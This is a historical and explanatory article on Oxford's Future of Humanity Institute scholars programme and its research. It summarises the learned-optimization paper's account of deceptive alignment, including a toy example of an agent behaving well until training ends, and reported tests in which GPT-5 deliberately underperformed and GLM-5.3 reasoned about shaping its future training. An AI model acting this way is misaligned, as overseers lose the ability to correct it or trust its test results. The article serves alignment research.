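# Research on AI and existential risk by the scholars of the Future of Humanity Institute's Research Scholars Programme

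## The programme and what its scholars published

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, above all existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's long-term potential. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the COVID-19 pandemic, and closed in April 2024.

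FHI's Research Scholars Programme hired people early in their research careers for two years and let them choose their own work. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt led it from its launch in 2018. Anders Sandberg (2024), who worked at FHI from 2006, wrote in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the idea came from a hiring problem, because people who applied for FHI jobs tended to know one narrow topic and have little interest in linking it to other research. He warned readers that his history would be neither complete nor unbiased. FHI hoped that two years inside the institute would ground scholars in macrostrategy, its term for the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term outcomes.

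### Selection, money and working time

Nine of about 150 applicants started the programme in October 2018, and ten of about 250 joined in the next intake. These figures come from *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* (2020) by Rose Hadshar, then the programme's project manager, who planned to take eight people in a third round. About 6 per cent of applicants joined in the first intake and 4 per cent in the second, but the acceptance rates were slightly higher because a few people turned down offers.

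Applicants had to list questions they were curious about and projects they thought valuable, and say what worried them most about their proposals. Those who advanced did a trial task and an interview. A member of the selection committee estimated from memory that just under half of the successful candidates were unknown to everyone on the committee before they applied. That is a sizeable share for a field as small as existential risk was in 2018.

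The programme had two grades of scholar, who did much the same work. Junior scholars needed roughly a first degree in a technical subject. The senior grade, *Senior Research Scholar* at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), required a master's degree and came with a 24-month contract at £32,236 to £36,609 a year, according to the job description. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended £1,298,023 for hiring future scholars and later a further $3,121,861 over two years for FHI's early-career programmes as a whole, according to Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of its grants.

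Most of a scholar's time was free. Four times a year, scholars could join a project cycle and spend six weeks working under a supervisor on a discrete research question they had picked. In the second year, they could take on a major project of three to six months, meant to produce something tangible. An adviser met each scholar every fortnight, and a board the scholar had picked reviewed progress every quarter.

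According to *Research Scholars Programme*, the Future of Humanity Institute's web page for applicants, scholars' work "need not be macrostrategy research, or even research", provided that long-term consequences guided their choice of it. Teaching, writing software, advising governments and setting up new institutions all qualified, so a list of publications is an incomplete record of how the scholars spent their two years. The six-week cycle may also have influenced what they published, since six weeks is enough for a forum post or a short paper but seldom for a large empirical study.

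In 2020 Hadshar asked the scholars what they made of so much freedom, and published unsigned answers from about 11 of the 19. She was recruiting at the time, and she selected and lightly edited the replies, so the complaints are more informative than the praise. Several people named freedom as the best thing about the programme and lack of guidance as the main problem, sometimes in the same answer. One advised newcomers to expect "a fair amount of freedom, but little guidance or structure".

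A scholar who had trained in mathematics explained why this was harder than it sounds. In mathematics, a supervisor had supplied the theorem to aim for, and a proof either worked or didn't. At FHI, the scholar could use any method from any discipline, but often had too little experience to tell whether a paper was good or whether slow progress meant the approach was wrong. One of the few philosophers felt academically isolated and wanted more senior people who knew the subject. Another scholar had so many talks and seminars in the first year that the research suffered. Another judged, with some irony, that the programme had done much more for personal growth and "soft skills" than for career or altruistic impact.

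### The highlights list

Around early 2021, FHI posted a list of 15 research pieces, each written or co-written by at least one scholar. The table sorts them by field and type of venue. Alignment, in the first row, means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend.

| Field | Journal articles | Preprints, reports and working papers | Forum and blog posts | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
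| AI alignment and forecasting | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| AI governance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Biological risk | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Long-term priorities and ethics | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The alignment row contains *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 preprint, and Ondrej Bajgar's working paper *Shared Safety Module*. The other three pieces are posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion. Jennifer Lin wrote *Transparency and AGI Safety*, and Lukas Finnveden wrote the other two, one of which extrapolates the performance of future GPT models. In governance, *Artificial Canaries*, on early warning signs of AI progress, appeared in the *International Journal of Interactive Multimedia and Artificial Intelligence*. The governance work also includes a preprint on how to classify questions in AI policy and a guide to the impact statements that the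 machine-learning conference NeurIPS had started to require.

The scholars' work on biology has the most conventional publication record. It includes two papers in *Health Security* and a large study of measures against COVID-19 in *Science*. The other biology items are a magazine article in *The Biochemist* and a submission to a UK parliamentary inquiry. The programme's two remaining publications are *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, in the journal *Global Policy*, and an FHI technical report on moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when unsure which ethical theory is right.

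None of the five alignment and forecasting pieces was published in a journal, probably more because of the field than because of the scholars. Alignment researchers at the time read each other's preprints and forum posts, whereas biosecurity had established journals that officials read. Outside checking was therefore uneven. Referees had to approve a *Science* paper before publication, while any criticism of a forum post came afterwards, in the comments.

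FHI made the list "incomplete-by-design" and picked items partly to illustrate different kinds of success, so it does not measure total output. It leaves out a significant amount of non-public work, whose value outsiders cannot judge. FHI listed software elsewhere on the page. The main example is Foretold.io, a free and open-source forecasting platform on which users could enter a full probability distribution instead of a single best guess. Scholars also advised the Czech and UK governments on COVID-19 and the Mexican government on its national AI strategy, and they ran summer schools and mentored younger researchers. The list stops in early 2021, before *Truthful AI*, a long paper on standards of truthfulness for AI systems that FHI researchers published later that year.

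### Whose work it was

Ten of the 15 pieces have more than one author, and the co-authors include senior FHI researchers, such as Sandberg and the philosopher Toby Ord, and people at other institutions. A reasonable rule is to include a piece in the programme's record if at least one author was a scholar when it was written, but to credit the programme only for the scholars' share of the work.

Applying the rule requires some inference, because FHI did not name the scholars on each paper. The best evidence is FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars*, which covers ten people who left in autumn 2020 and names eight of them: Ashwin Acharya, Ondrej Bajgar, Max Daniel, Ozzie Gooen, Chris van Merwijk, Cassidy Nelson, Carina Prunkl and Xavier Tierney. Together, these eight account for nine of the 15 pieces on the highlights list.

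After their time as scholars, Nelson stayed at FHI as acting co-lead of the biotechnology team, van Merwijk as a researcher in the AI safety team, and Daniel as manager of the programme itself. Anything they wrote after autumn 2020 is therefore staff work rather than scholars' work.

Elimination identifies the scholars behind most of the remaining pieces. Finnveden and Jennifer Lin each wrote their posts alone, so they must have been scholars. Toby Newberry wrote the moral uncertainty report with Ord, and Carla Zoe Cremer wrote *Artificial Canaries* with Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge, which leaves Newberry and Cremer as the scholars. Elimination does not work for the COVID-19 study, and an FHI affiliation does not help much there because permanent staff and doctoral students used the same one.

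Affiliations can still rule out some authors as scholars. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a journalist's history from November 2024, Ough credits two research scholars with helping the FHI researcher Owain Evans create a widely used benchmark of AI truthfulness, presumably TruthfulQA (2021). Evans wrote that paper with Stephanie Lin and Jacob Hilton, and Hilton gave his affiliation as OpenAI. Lin is therefore the likely scholar, and Ough's count looks one too high.

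### Contemporary assessment

The main outside assessment from those years is a series of annual reviews of AI safety research by someone who posts as Larks on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, and on LessWrong, a related site. Larks wrote for donors and compared each organisation's output with its spending. Larks commented on at least seven of the 15 highlighted pieces, usually within about a year of publication, and was willing to call a paper unconvincing.

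These are still one person's judgements. Larks assessed organisations, so scholars' papers appear alongside those of permanent staff, and the learned-optimization paper appears under a different institute. Larks reviewed the paper Nelson co-wrote on the convergence of AI and biotechnology, but acknowledged not having read FHI's other work on biological risk, which includes up to four of the 15 highlighted pieces. In 2021 Larks added that readers should assume a possible conflict of interest with every organisation reviewed.

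Researchers have no established way to tell whether the programme caused any of this work. An evaluator who audited 17 AI safety training programmes in 2026 found that none had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other control group. The obvious test would be to compare scholars with applicants who narrowly missed selection, but FHI's programme, with 19 scholars in two intakes, was probably too small to give a clear result on its own.

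### The freeze and the closure

In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged, froze the institute's fundraising and hiring. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and reports that it covered new research scholars, though the Faculty occasionally relaxed it after negotiation. Every former staff member Ough spoke to about it believed that the Faculty meant to stifle FHI's work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had also worked there, partly blamed FHI, saying that its uncooperativeness repeatedly did it serious harm. The university gave Ough only a general statement about reviewing its research structures, so its side of the dispute is largely missing.

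Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. In his letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised Bostrom's management, including his neglect of relations with the university. In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024, according to its closing statement.

The last scholars' departure is harder to date. Ten had left by the end of 2020. The rest of the first two intakes were on two-year contracts, and the second round of hiring took place in early 2019, so those contracts would normally have run out during 2021. In the summer of 2020 the Future of Humanity Institute advertised about eight more posts, likely to start in spring 2021. It is unclear how many people took them up despite the freeze. Fin Moorhouse, a former scholar according to his Longview staff profile, *Fin Moorhouse*, may have been one. Anyone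 who started that spring on the standard contract would have finished in spring 2023, so the last scholars most likely left in 2023, and by April 2024 at the latest.

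## Learned goals in AI systems and forecasts of language-model performance

Programmers specify a neural network's behaviour indirectly. They choose a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters until the score is high. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what happens if a network trained this way develops a goal that differs from the score.

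Chris van Merwijk was the only research scholar among the paper's five authors. The forum edition, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which evhub posted in 2019, lists him, Evan Hubinger, Vladimir Mikulik and Joar Skalse as equal contributors, so about a quarter of the paper can fairly be credited to the programme. The fifth author was Scott Garrabrant. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, supported the research.

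### Mesa-optimizers and inner alignment

Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is useful because it keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because a person, not the cap, searched through possible designs.

Training algorithms do meet the definition. The usual one, gradient descent, changes a network's parameters in small steps that each improve the score. In the paper's terms, gradient descent is the *base optimizer* and the score is the *base objective*. If training happens to produce a network that also runs a search, that network is a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" was chosen as the opposite of "meta"), and the goal guiding its search is the *mesa-objective*. The mesa-objective is whatever goal led to good scores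 during training, and nobody writes it down.

The system can then end up with the wrong goal in two ways. The programmers may choose a score that fails to capture what they want, which is the problem of *outer alignment*. Or the score may be fine while the network pursues something else, the problem of *inner alignment*. The paper draws an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but produced brains that care about food, company and avoiding pain, so people may decide to have no children. The authors did not expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny and used it only to explain the terms.

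Their argument about when mesa-optimizers will appear compares two places where the work of finding good actions can happen. Training can do the work in advance by building in rules of thumb, or the network can do it on the spot by searching. Suppose an environment contains N situations that each need a different policy. Measure effort in bits, where one bit halves the set of options still in play. Training has P bits to spend, and producing a network capable of x bits of search costs f(x) of them. Training has to spread the remainder over all N situations, whereas the network can apply its search in full to whichever situation comes up. The best choice of x is the one that maximizes

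(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose each bit of search takes ten bits of training. With 5 situations, those ten bits could instead have added 2 bits of tuning to each, more than the one bit that search adds, so built-in rules work better. With 100 situations, they would have added only a tenth of a bit to each, so search is better. More varied environments therefore favour mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues described this as a toy model with questionable simplifications, and it does not specify f(x) for any real network.

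Compression also favors search. A general method for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in one very long maze, so a training process biased towards simple networks might find the general method even if it only ever sees that one maze. Tasks that involve predicting people may also encourage search, because reasoning about planners requires some of the abilities used in planning. But gradient descent moves in small steps, and a partial search algorithm may be useless, so training might never reach a complete one. Penalizing slow computation should also discourage search, but the authors thought it would make any mesa-optimizer that did arise more likely to pursue a convenient substitute for the base objective, because working out what serves the base objective takes time.

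A mesa-optimizer is *pseudo-aligned* if its goal agrees with the base objective on the training data but not everywhere else. For example, an agent might be rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door, and nothing else, is red. Reaching doors and reaching red things earn identical scores, so training cannot separate the two goals. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent may skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door.

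The paper distinguishes three kinds of pseudo-alignment:

- **Proxy alignment:** the network pursues something that goes along with the base objective in training. A cleaning robot whose goal is to collect dust will vacuum the floor, until it finds that the soil in a potted plant is a better source.
- **Approximate alignment:** the network cannot represent the base objective exactly and pursues a near copy.
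- **Suboptimality alignment:** a mistake keeps the network's behaviour good. A robot meant to clean might have the goal of reducing the amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believe that the dirt it removes is destroyed. Better information would make it a worse cleaner.

### Deceptive alignment

In the case that worried the authors most, a mesa-optimizer scores well because scoring badly would lead training to change its goal. They called this *deceptive alignment* and gave three conditions for it:

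1. The mesa-optimizer's objective extends across parameter updates, so that what happens after the next update matters to it.
2. It can model the fact that training is selecting it for some base objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because of something it does itself.

Without the first condition, the network has no reason to protect its goal from an update. Without the second, it does not model how its present behaviour affects its future goal, and without the third it has no reason to wait.

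The paper's example is a grid of nine squares. The base objective rewards an agent for reaching corner A, but the agent's own goal is to reach corner B in as many of the five episodes as possible. Training can modify the agent after each of the first two episodes, and if the agent visits B in either one, its goal permanently changes to reaching A.

| Strategy | Episodes 1–2 (training) | Episodes 3–5 (after training) | Visits to B |
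|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B straight away | B, then A | A, A, A | 1 |
| Go to A until training ends | A, A | B, B, B | 3 |

An agent that knows these rules achieves its own goal better if it behaves well first. This result depends heavily on the set-up, in which the agent has complete information and one slip changes its goal completely. With only one episode after training, the two strategies would do equally well. But real deployments tend to be much longer relative to training than in this example, which makes waiting more attractive.

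Hubinger and colleagues also argued that once a network behaves perfectly for strategic reasons, its real goal has almost no effect on its outputs, so training has little to correct and the goal "crystallizes". They thought there were more routes to this outcome than to genuine alignment, because many goals fit the training data and most of them are wrong. This second argument is weaker than the grid example, because counting the goals that fit the data does not show how likely gradient descent is to find each one.

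### Do real networks have goals?

The main objection is that a trained network may contain no search for a single goal. It could be a large collection of overlapping heuristics, in which case it may have no definite mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues partly conceded this, writing that "optimizer" had no general and precise definition and that it was hard to determine with existing tools whether a given network was one. In a footnote, they said it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for a coherent goal. They ran no experiments because they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

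That footnote can support either side, since the danger is smaller than the paper suggests if search is not sufficient for a coherent goal, but networks without search can also be dangerous if it is not necessary. The best reply to the objection is that the three conditions for deception concern what a system aims at, knows and expects, and a system could meet them through a mechanism other than search. Language models that reason in text before acting have made this easier to investigate, because researchers can look for the relevant reasoning without first finding a search algorithm in the network. The text may not accurately describe what drives the model, but it gives researchers much more evidence than they had in 2019.

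Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI models for deception, reported in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* (2025) that GPT-5 sometimes served a long-term goal by deliberately underperforming in tests to avoid losing capabilities. GPT-5 was deceptive less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3. The goals that Apollo wrote into the model's instructions significantly influenced its deceptive behaviour, so the tests are better evidence that a model can underperform strategically than that training gives it a hidden goal worth protecting.

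The evidence on the second condition is more direct. OpenAI observed elaborate reasoning about tests and grading, which it calls metagaming, by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. This reasoning sometimes made it hard to tell whether a model thought it was in training. A model might also recognize a safety evaluation but wrongly conclude that the graders rewarded following every instruction, including dangerous ones. Unlike the agent in the grid, real models evidently often do not know exactly what training rewards.

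The closest match so far to the 2019 argument comes from GLM-5.3, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape later models. For instance, it considered that a misaligned action might be reinforced and become more likely in future. Højmark and Newman noticed this while reading transcripts of ordinary behavioural tests for Apollo. They had not tried to elicit it, and the test environments mentioned neither training nor future models. Their best guess is that this reasoning developed from metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning.

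This is relevant to the first two conditions, because the model considered consequences beyond the current episode and how training might change it. It is not a case of deceptive alignment, since GLM-5.3 appeared to regard the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers intended. The concern is that a model with bad goals could protect them by the same reasoning. The transcripts also do not establish that the network contains a mesa-optimizer in the paper's strict sense. But objecting that such reasoning is purely hypothetical, which would have been reasonable in 2019, no longer is.

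Researchers still poorly understand why training makes some tendencies more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published on 3 December with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a formal way to measure the training pressures behind such changes and tests it on several reinforcement-learning set-ups. The 2019 paper discussed those pressures only in words and toy models, so such measurements could eventually settle whether its claim about crystallizing goals is right.

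### Two posts on prediction and transparency

Lukas Finnveden used the paper's distinction in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, a 2021 post on the AI Alignment Forum. A training objective is "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that performs perfectly on it is aligned with human goals. Hubinger had argued that some proposals relying on prediction probably fail this test, because ideal prediction means weighing every program that could have produced the data, and some of those programs might contain agents trying to gain influence through the predictions. Finnveden replied that a model that always predicts correctly cannot manipulate people this way, since any departure from the right answer would make it less accurate. The danger, he argued, is a model that predicts well in training and gives up accuracy later, which is an inner alignment problem. He made an exception for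 predictions that affect the events they are about. In the comments, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah agreed with the reclassification but disliked the definition, because "optimal" depends on which data one has in mind. Another commenter objected that Finnveden's version required an AI to assume it was not in a simulation. Finnveden acknowledged that he was mostly clarifying terminology. The clarification is useful, but reclassifying the problem does not make it easier to solve.

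Jennifer Lin's *Transparency and AGI safety*, also from 2021, is about how to detect a bad goal. Lin argued that researchers probably need to understand a network's internal workings to guard against misbehaviour that emerges in training. Adversarial training, which deliberately looks for inputs that make a model fail, is not guaranteed to find them all, and formal verification requires a description of all possible inputs. Perfect transparency would also let developers discard a model while it was still acquiring a dangerous ability. Lin nevertheless thought that advanced AI was fairly likely to go well by default, because the first system to speed up safety research might be a text-writing tool with no long-range goals. Lin also wanted to study transparency to improve forecasts of AI progress. Shah agreed that it would help with safety directly, but saw better ways to improve forecasts.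 A second commenter pointed out that a model might form a catastrophic plan only after deployment, when the inspection was over. This commenter also considered an AI safety researcher an especially dangerous kind of AI, since writing clearly for people requires a good model of them. Lin conceded that the argument for a safe research tool arriving first had a gap, but the case for transparency does not depend on that argument.

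### Extrapolating GPT-N

Lin was also sceptical of forecasts based on computing power, because they assume that existing methods will keep improving with scale. Finnveden had made one such forecast in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, posted in 2020, a few months after OpenAI described its language model GPT-3. OpenAI had published test results for eight versions of the model, up to the full 175-billion-parameter version. Finnveden asked how the scores would rise if developers kept making the models larger.

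He first put the tests on a common scale by subtracting the score expected from random guessing and dividing by the gap between that score and the maximum. On a test with four options per question, random guessing earns 25 per cent, so a score of 70 per cent becomes 45/75, or 0.6. He grouped the tests into 11 categories, such as translation and reading comprehension, and gave each category equal weight in the average. Some of the maximums were rough estimates. He set them about 5 per cent above the human score where one was known, and guessed the maximum for translation.

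Finnveden plotted scores against *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), rather than against model size. All eight models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, far more than was efficient for the small ones. The small models were therefore unusually good for their size, and a plot against size would have understated the gains from scaling. Using loss assumes that two models with equal loss do about equally well on the tests, regardless of how they reached that loss.

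On that plot, most categories rose in fairly straight lines at similar rates. Finnveden extended them with straight lines and with S-curves that flatten near the maximum. He preferred the S-curves as a median guess but thought they were more likely to be too low than too high. To estimate what reaching a given loss would require, he used OpenAI's published scaling laws, which relate loss to the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. One pass through the data takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and he assumed that one dollar bought 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations.

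| Training compute relative to GPT-3 | Approximate cost at 2020 prices | Finnveden's view of near-maximum scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | $100 million | Would be somewhat surprising |
| 1,000 times | $1 billion | About the earliest plausible point |
| 100,000 to 1 million times | $100 billion to $1 trillion | More likely than not |

He cut the last estimate to $10–100 billion after allowing for better software and possible data shortages. Five to ten years of cheaper hardware would lower it to about $1–10 billion.

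Three categories did not fit the pattern. In arithmetic and in unscrambling words, the smaller models made no progress and the largest ones suddenly improved. Finnveden suspected that these tasks were narrow and became easy once a model had learned the right method. The third exception, ANLI, tests whether a model can tell if a statement is consistent with a passage. Its makers had people write questions to fool a language model, retrained the model and repeated the process over three rounds. Even the full GPT-3 had barely begun to improve on it.

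Finnveden also compared his result with a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated the size of a transformative AI model partly from the computing power of the human brain. Near-maximum test scores seemed to need roughly as many parameters as Cotra's median estimate, around 10¹⁵. He took this as some support for her figure, but the support was weak because her 80 per cent range, from 3 × 10¹¹ to 10¹⁸ parameters, would have included nearly any answer.

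### How the forecasts held up

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2023), a series page that shares its title with the first post, links to two updates. The 2022 update added PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, whose results broadly continued the trend. By then DeepMind had published new scaling laws, known as Chinchilla after the model it trained to test them. They showed that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little data, and could get better performance from the same computing power.

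Two kinds of forecast had agreed in 2020, partly because of a scaling law that turned out to be wrong. Under the new scaling laws, extrapolating test scores implied high scores sooner, while starting from a brain-sized number of parameters implied a later date, because a model of that size needed far more data. When Finnveden put the new laws into his copy of Cotra's brain-based estimate, the median compute requirement rose about 300-fold.

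In the 2023 update, Finnveden switched to the Chinchilla laws and added Google's PaLM-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4. PaLM-2 was close to the trend, although he had to rely on a leaked account of its size. For GPT-4 he used an outside estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about 60 times GPT-3's total. OpenAI had reported results on only four of the more than 20 tests in his original set. GPT-4 beat the projection on school science questions, matched it on common-sense completion of everyday scenes, and fell short on pronoun puzzles and on reading that involved arithmetic. Its average was on trend, though Finnveden had expected slightly better after three years of improved methods. Four nearly solved tests were also weak evidence.

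A commenter objected that S-curves do not describe how neural networks scale and recommended a "broken" scaling law, which has several segments joined by bends. Finnveden answered that his data were too noisy to fit a line through the last few points. But he thought it plausible that the speed at which models first improve on guessing may be a poor guide to how fast they approach the maximum. His arithmetic results contained a sharp bend that anyone extrapolating from the smaller models alone would have missed. A smooth average over 11 categories can hide a jump in the one ability that matters for a particular purpose.

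In late 2026 most of these tests are too easy to separate the leading models, and developers have moved on to harder ones. This fits the direction of the 2020 forecast but does not confirm its cost figures, because developers have since changed their training methods as well as the size of their models. Finnveden's view of what high scores would mean has held up better than his precise numbers. He expected models at that level to be able to automate customer service, routine office tasks and simple programming, but he warned that adoption could take years and doubted that the models could take over most of the economy.

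## Proposals for governing AI

Finnveden extrapolated how soon language models might master certain tasks, while other scholars worked on how researchers, companies and governments should prepare. Their proposals range from a paragraph at the end of a research paper to new institutions for judging whether AI systems tell the truth.

### Impact statements

In 2020 NeurIPS first required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. Few had written such a statement before. Carolyn Ashurst, Carina Prunkl and five co-authors published *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement* in time for the first round. Prunkl was a research scholar, and Ashurst may have been one too.

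The guide advises researchers to start from their research and ask which applications it could make possible, how those applications might affect society, and what could improve the outcome. It gives the same advice for theoretical papers, even though they are further from any application. Larks liked that suggestion. He also admired the timing, because anyone who searched the web for help with the new requirement would find the guide.

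Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues followed it in 2021 with an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that compared the requirement with ethics boards for human-subject research and with the impact sections of grant applications. They thought it could help researchers anticipate harms and strengthen norms of responsible research. But there was no recognized good practice to copy, the work took time away from research, and the effects of basic research are hard to predict. They recommended better guidance, more openness about how the conference used the statements, and incentives to take the exercise seriously.

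The weak point is the incentives, since authors are describing the harms of papers they want accepted. In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist on which authors indicate, among other things, whether they have discussed negative societal impacts. Authors can now address these impacts much more briefly.

### Early warning signs

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed a way to decide which advances across the whole field deserve attention from regulators and the public, whereas an impact statement covers only one paper. Of the two authors, only Cremer was in the Research Scholars Programme. An earlier version won the best-paper prize at a 2020 workshop, according to the Future of Humanity Institute.

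They saw a gap between two existing kinds of work. Surveys collect experts' forecasts of when AI will reach some distant milestone, but the experts disagree widely and the surveys don't show why. Other projects track current progress on many measures without establishing which ones matter most. A "canary", named after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air, is a present-day advance that makes many later ones more likely.

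The method has three steps. First, organizers choose an event they care about and ask experts what stands in its way. Cremer and Whittlestone advised asking machine-learning researchers about the limitations of the methods they use every day, rather than for milestones on the road to human-level AI, because nobody has expertise in the latter. They also advised asking psychologists which human abilities machines lack. Each limitation then becomes a milestone. Second, the experts draw a map with an arrow from milestone A to milestone B wherever progress on A would help with B. Third, they look for milestones with unusually many outgoing arrows, or for a bottleneck that has to be cleared before later milestones can be reached.

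Cremer and Whittlestone's main example is high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as AI that performs like an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. The workshop version, *Canaries in Technology Mines*, drew on interviews with 25 experts, 14 of them in machine learning or computer science and the rest in fields such as philosophy, psychology and neuroscience. One of the opening questions was what deep learning would never be able to do. The answers produced 34 milestones, from grammar and common sense to conscious perception. Some overlapped because Cremer and Whittlestone kept each expert's wording.

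One of the resulting canaries is *flexible memory*, the ability to store knowledge in a form that a system can retrieve, reuse and update. An arrow leads into it from abstract representation, since a system cannot store everything it perceives in full detail. Five arrows lead out:

| Later ability | Why flexible memory should help |
|---|---|
| Reinterpreting old data | The system has to retrieve and alter what it stored |
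| Learning from changing data | It has to revise stored information as new data arrives |
| Learning continually | It has to keep earlier knowledge usable over time |
| Acting where rewards come late | It has to remember which actions preceded a reward |
| Reasoning by analogy | It has to compare a new case with earlier ones |

The other canary in the workshop version is *symbol-like representation*, the ability to break an input into discrete, reusable parts. Cremer and Whittlestone expected it to underpin grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory. The 2021 article added a third canary, the ability to reason about things not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

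These results illustrate the method but do not test it, because the two authors left out its central step, which is to have a varied group argue about the arrows. The experts supplied the milestones, but the authors drew the arrows themselves in both versions, as they plainly acknowledged.

#### What has appeared since

Several of the 34 milestones are now routine. AI systems in late 2026 write grammatical prose, follow the plot of a long text, answer open-ended questions about images and prove difficult mathematical theorems. The canaries are harder to judge. A language model that keeps, searches and corrects notes in a file has something that behaves like flexible memory, but its underlying network may not change while it does so. The paper's definition does not make clear whether this counts.

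Symbol-like representation is a more awkward case, because grammar and mathematical reasoning were supposed to depend on it and AI systems now have both abilities. It was not a useful canary, either because neural networks acquired such representations without anyone treating this as a warning, or because the arrows linking it to the later abilities were wrong and those abilities did not need it.

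The map also assumes that abilities arrive roughly in sequence, but training larger language models on more text improved many of them together. The experts named "scalability" as a missing ability, by which they meant learning new things without disproportionately more data and computing power. Developers instead made much of their progress by supplying more of both. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledged part of this problem, writing that a canary is useful only if some time passes before the abilities that follow it.

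Their other example, election manipulation, has held up better. To find warning signs, they suggested interviewing people who run online influence campaigns about what holds them back. One plausible answer was that social-media bots conversed so poorly that targets noticed and stopped replying. Specialists in language technology would then map the advances that could remove this obstacle. Language models have since largely overcome it, so the paper identified the right kind of progress, although better conversation does not show that manipulation changes election results. As the authors had expected, the narrower question could also be answered more concretely than one about "human-level AI".

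#### Would anyone heed the warning?

Larks reviewed the workshop version and felt that it did not really address an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The argument starts from an experiment in which three quarters of students who sat alone in a room filling with smoke reacted, but far fewer did when the other people in the room stayed calm. In his view, a fire alarm helps mainly by making it socially acceptable to react, and less by providing evidence of fire. He thought that no such alarm existed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, and that none would come in time, because people could respond to each advance by saying that AGI was still far off.

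Events have mostly supported his view. The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, making art and driving cars as achievements that people had proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI systems reached them without any general agreement that AGI was close.

Cremer and Whittlestone's proposal offers a partial answer, though they did not present it as one. Past achievements failed as alarms partly because nobody had agreed beforehand what they would mean. A large group of experts who had published a map and voted on its disputed arrows would find it harder to dismiss a canary once it appeared. Cremer and Whittlestone also wanted citizens to discuss the canaries in public assemblies and consultations, which could spread that agreement beyond the experts. A regulator needs much less than universal agreement to decide which research to monitor.

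Another part of their advice works against this. They preferred false alarms to missed warnings, so they suggested a low threshold for calling something a canary. That is sensible for a watch list, where a mistake wastes some attention, but people stop reacting to frequent false alarms. Larks's objection therefore holds if the aim is to prompt a collective response, but it is much weaker if the aim is to direct monitoring.

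The authors also worried that a good account of what AI lacks doubles as a research agenda for building it. They judged that the benefits of public deliberation outweighed this risk, but did not estimate either.

### Standards of truthfulness

Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and six co-authors proposed a more specific form of regulation in *Truthful AI* (2021). At least two of the eight, Lukas Finnveden and Luca Righetti, came from the scholars programme. The others included researchers at OpenAI and at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

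They were concerned that a capable language system, which can produce many coherent statements, will choose among them by whatever criterion its training rewarded. If that criterion is sales, the system will tend to make statements that increase sales, whether or not they are true. It could tell a different falsehood to each of millions of customers without anyone having intended to deceive them. Laws against fraud and social norms against lying often depend on intent, so they are poorly suited to such a system.

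#### Why not simply require honesty?

The paper distinguished *honest* AI systems, which say only what they believe, from *truthful* ones, which say only what is true. If a system mistakes a passing bird for a plane and says "It's a plane", it is honest but not truthful.

They preferred a rule requiring truthfulness to one requiring honesty for two reasons. Checking honesty requires knowing what an AI system believes, and it is unclear what belief means for such a system. An honesty rule would also create a loophole, because a company that profits from a false claim could end up with a system that sincerely believes it and so passes every honesty test. They also considered a rule against harmful falsehoods, but enforcing one would mean tracing the consequences of each statement, and some victims never learn that they were deceived.

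No system can be right all the time, so the proposed rule forbids only *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. In the example, "It's a plane" would break the rule only if a good contemporary system could have told the difference. The standard would become stricter as the technology improved. The authors thought society could hold AI to a higher standard than people, because monitoring software is cheaper and less intrusive than monitoring people, and few would defend a machine's right to lie.

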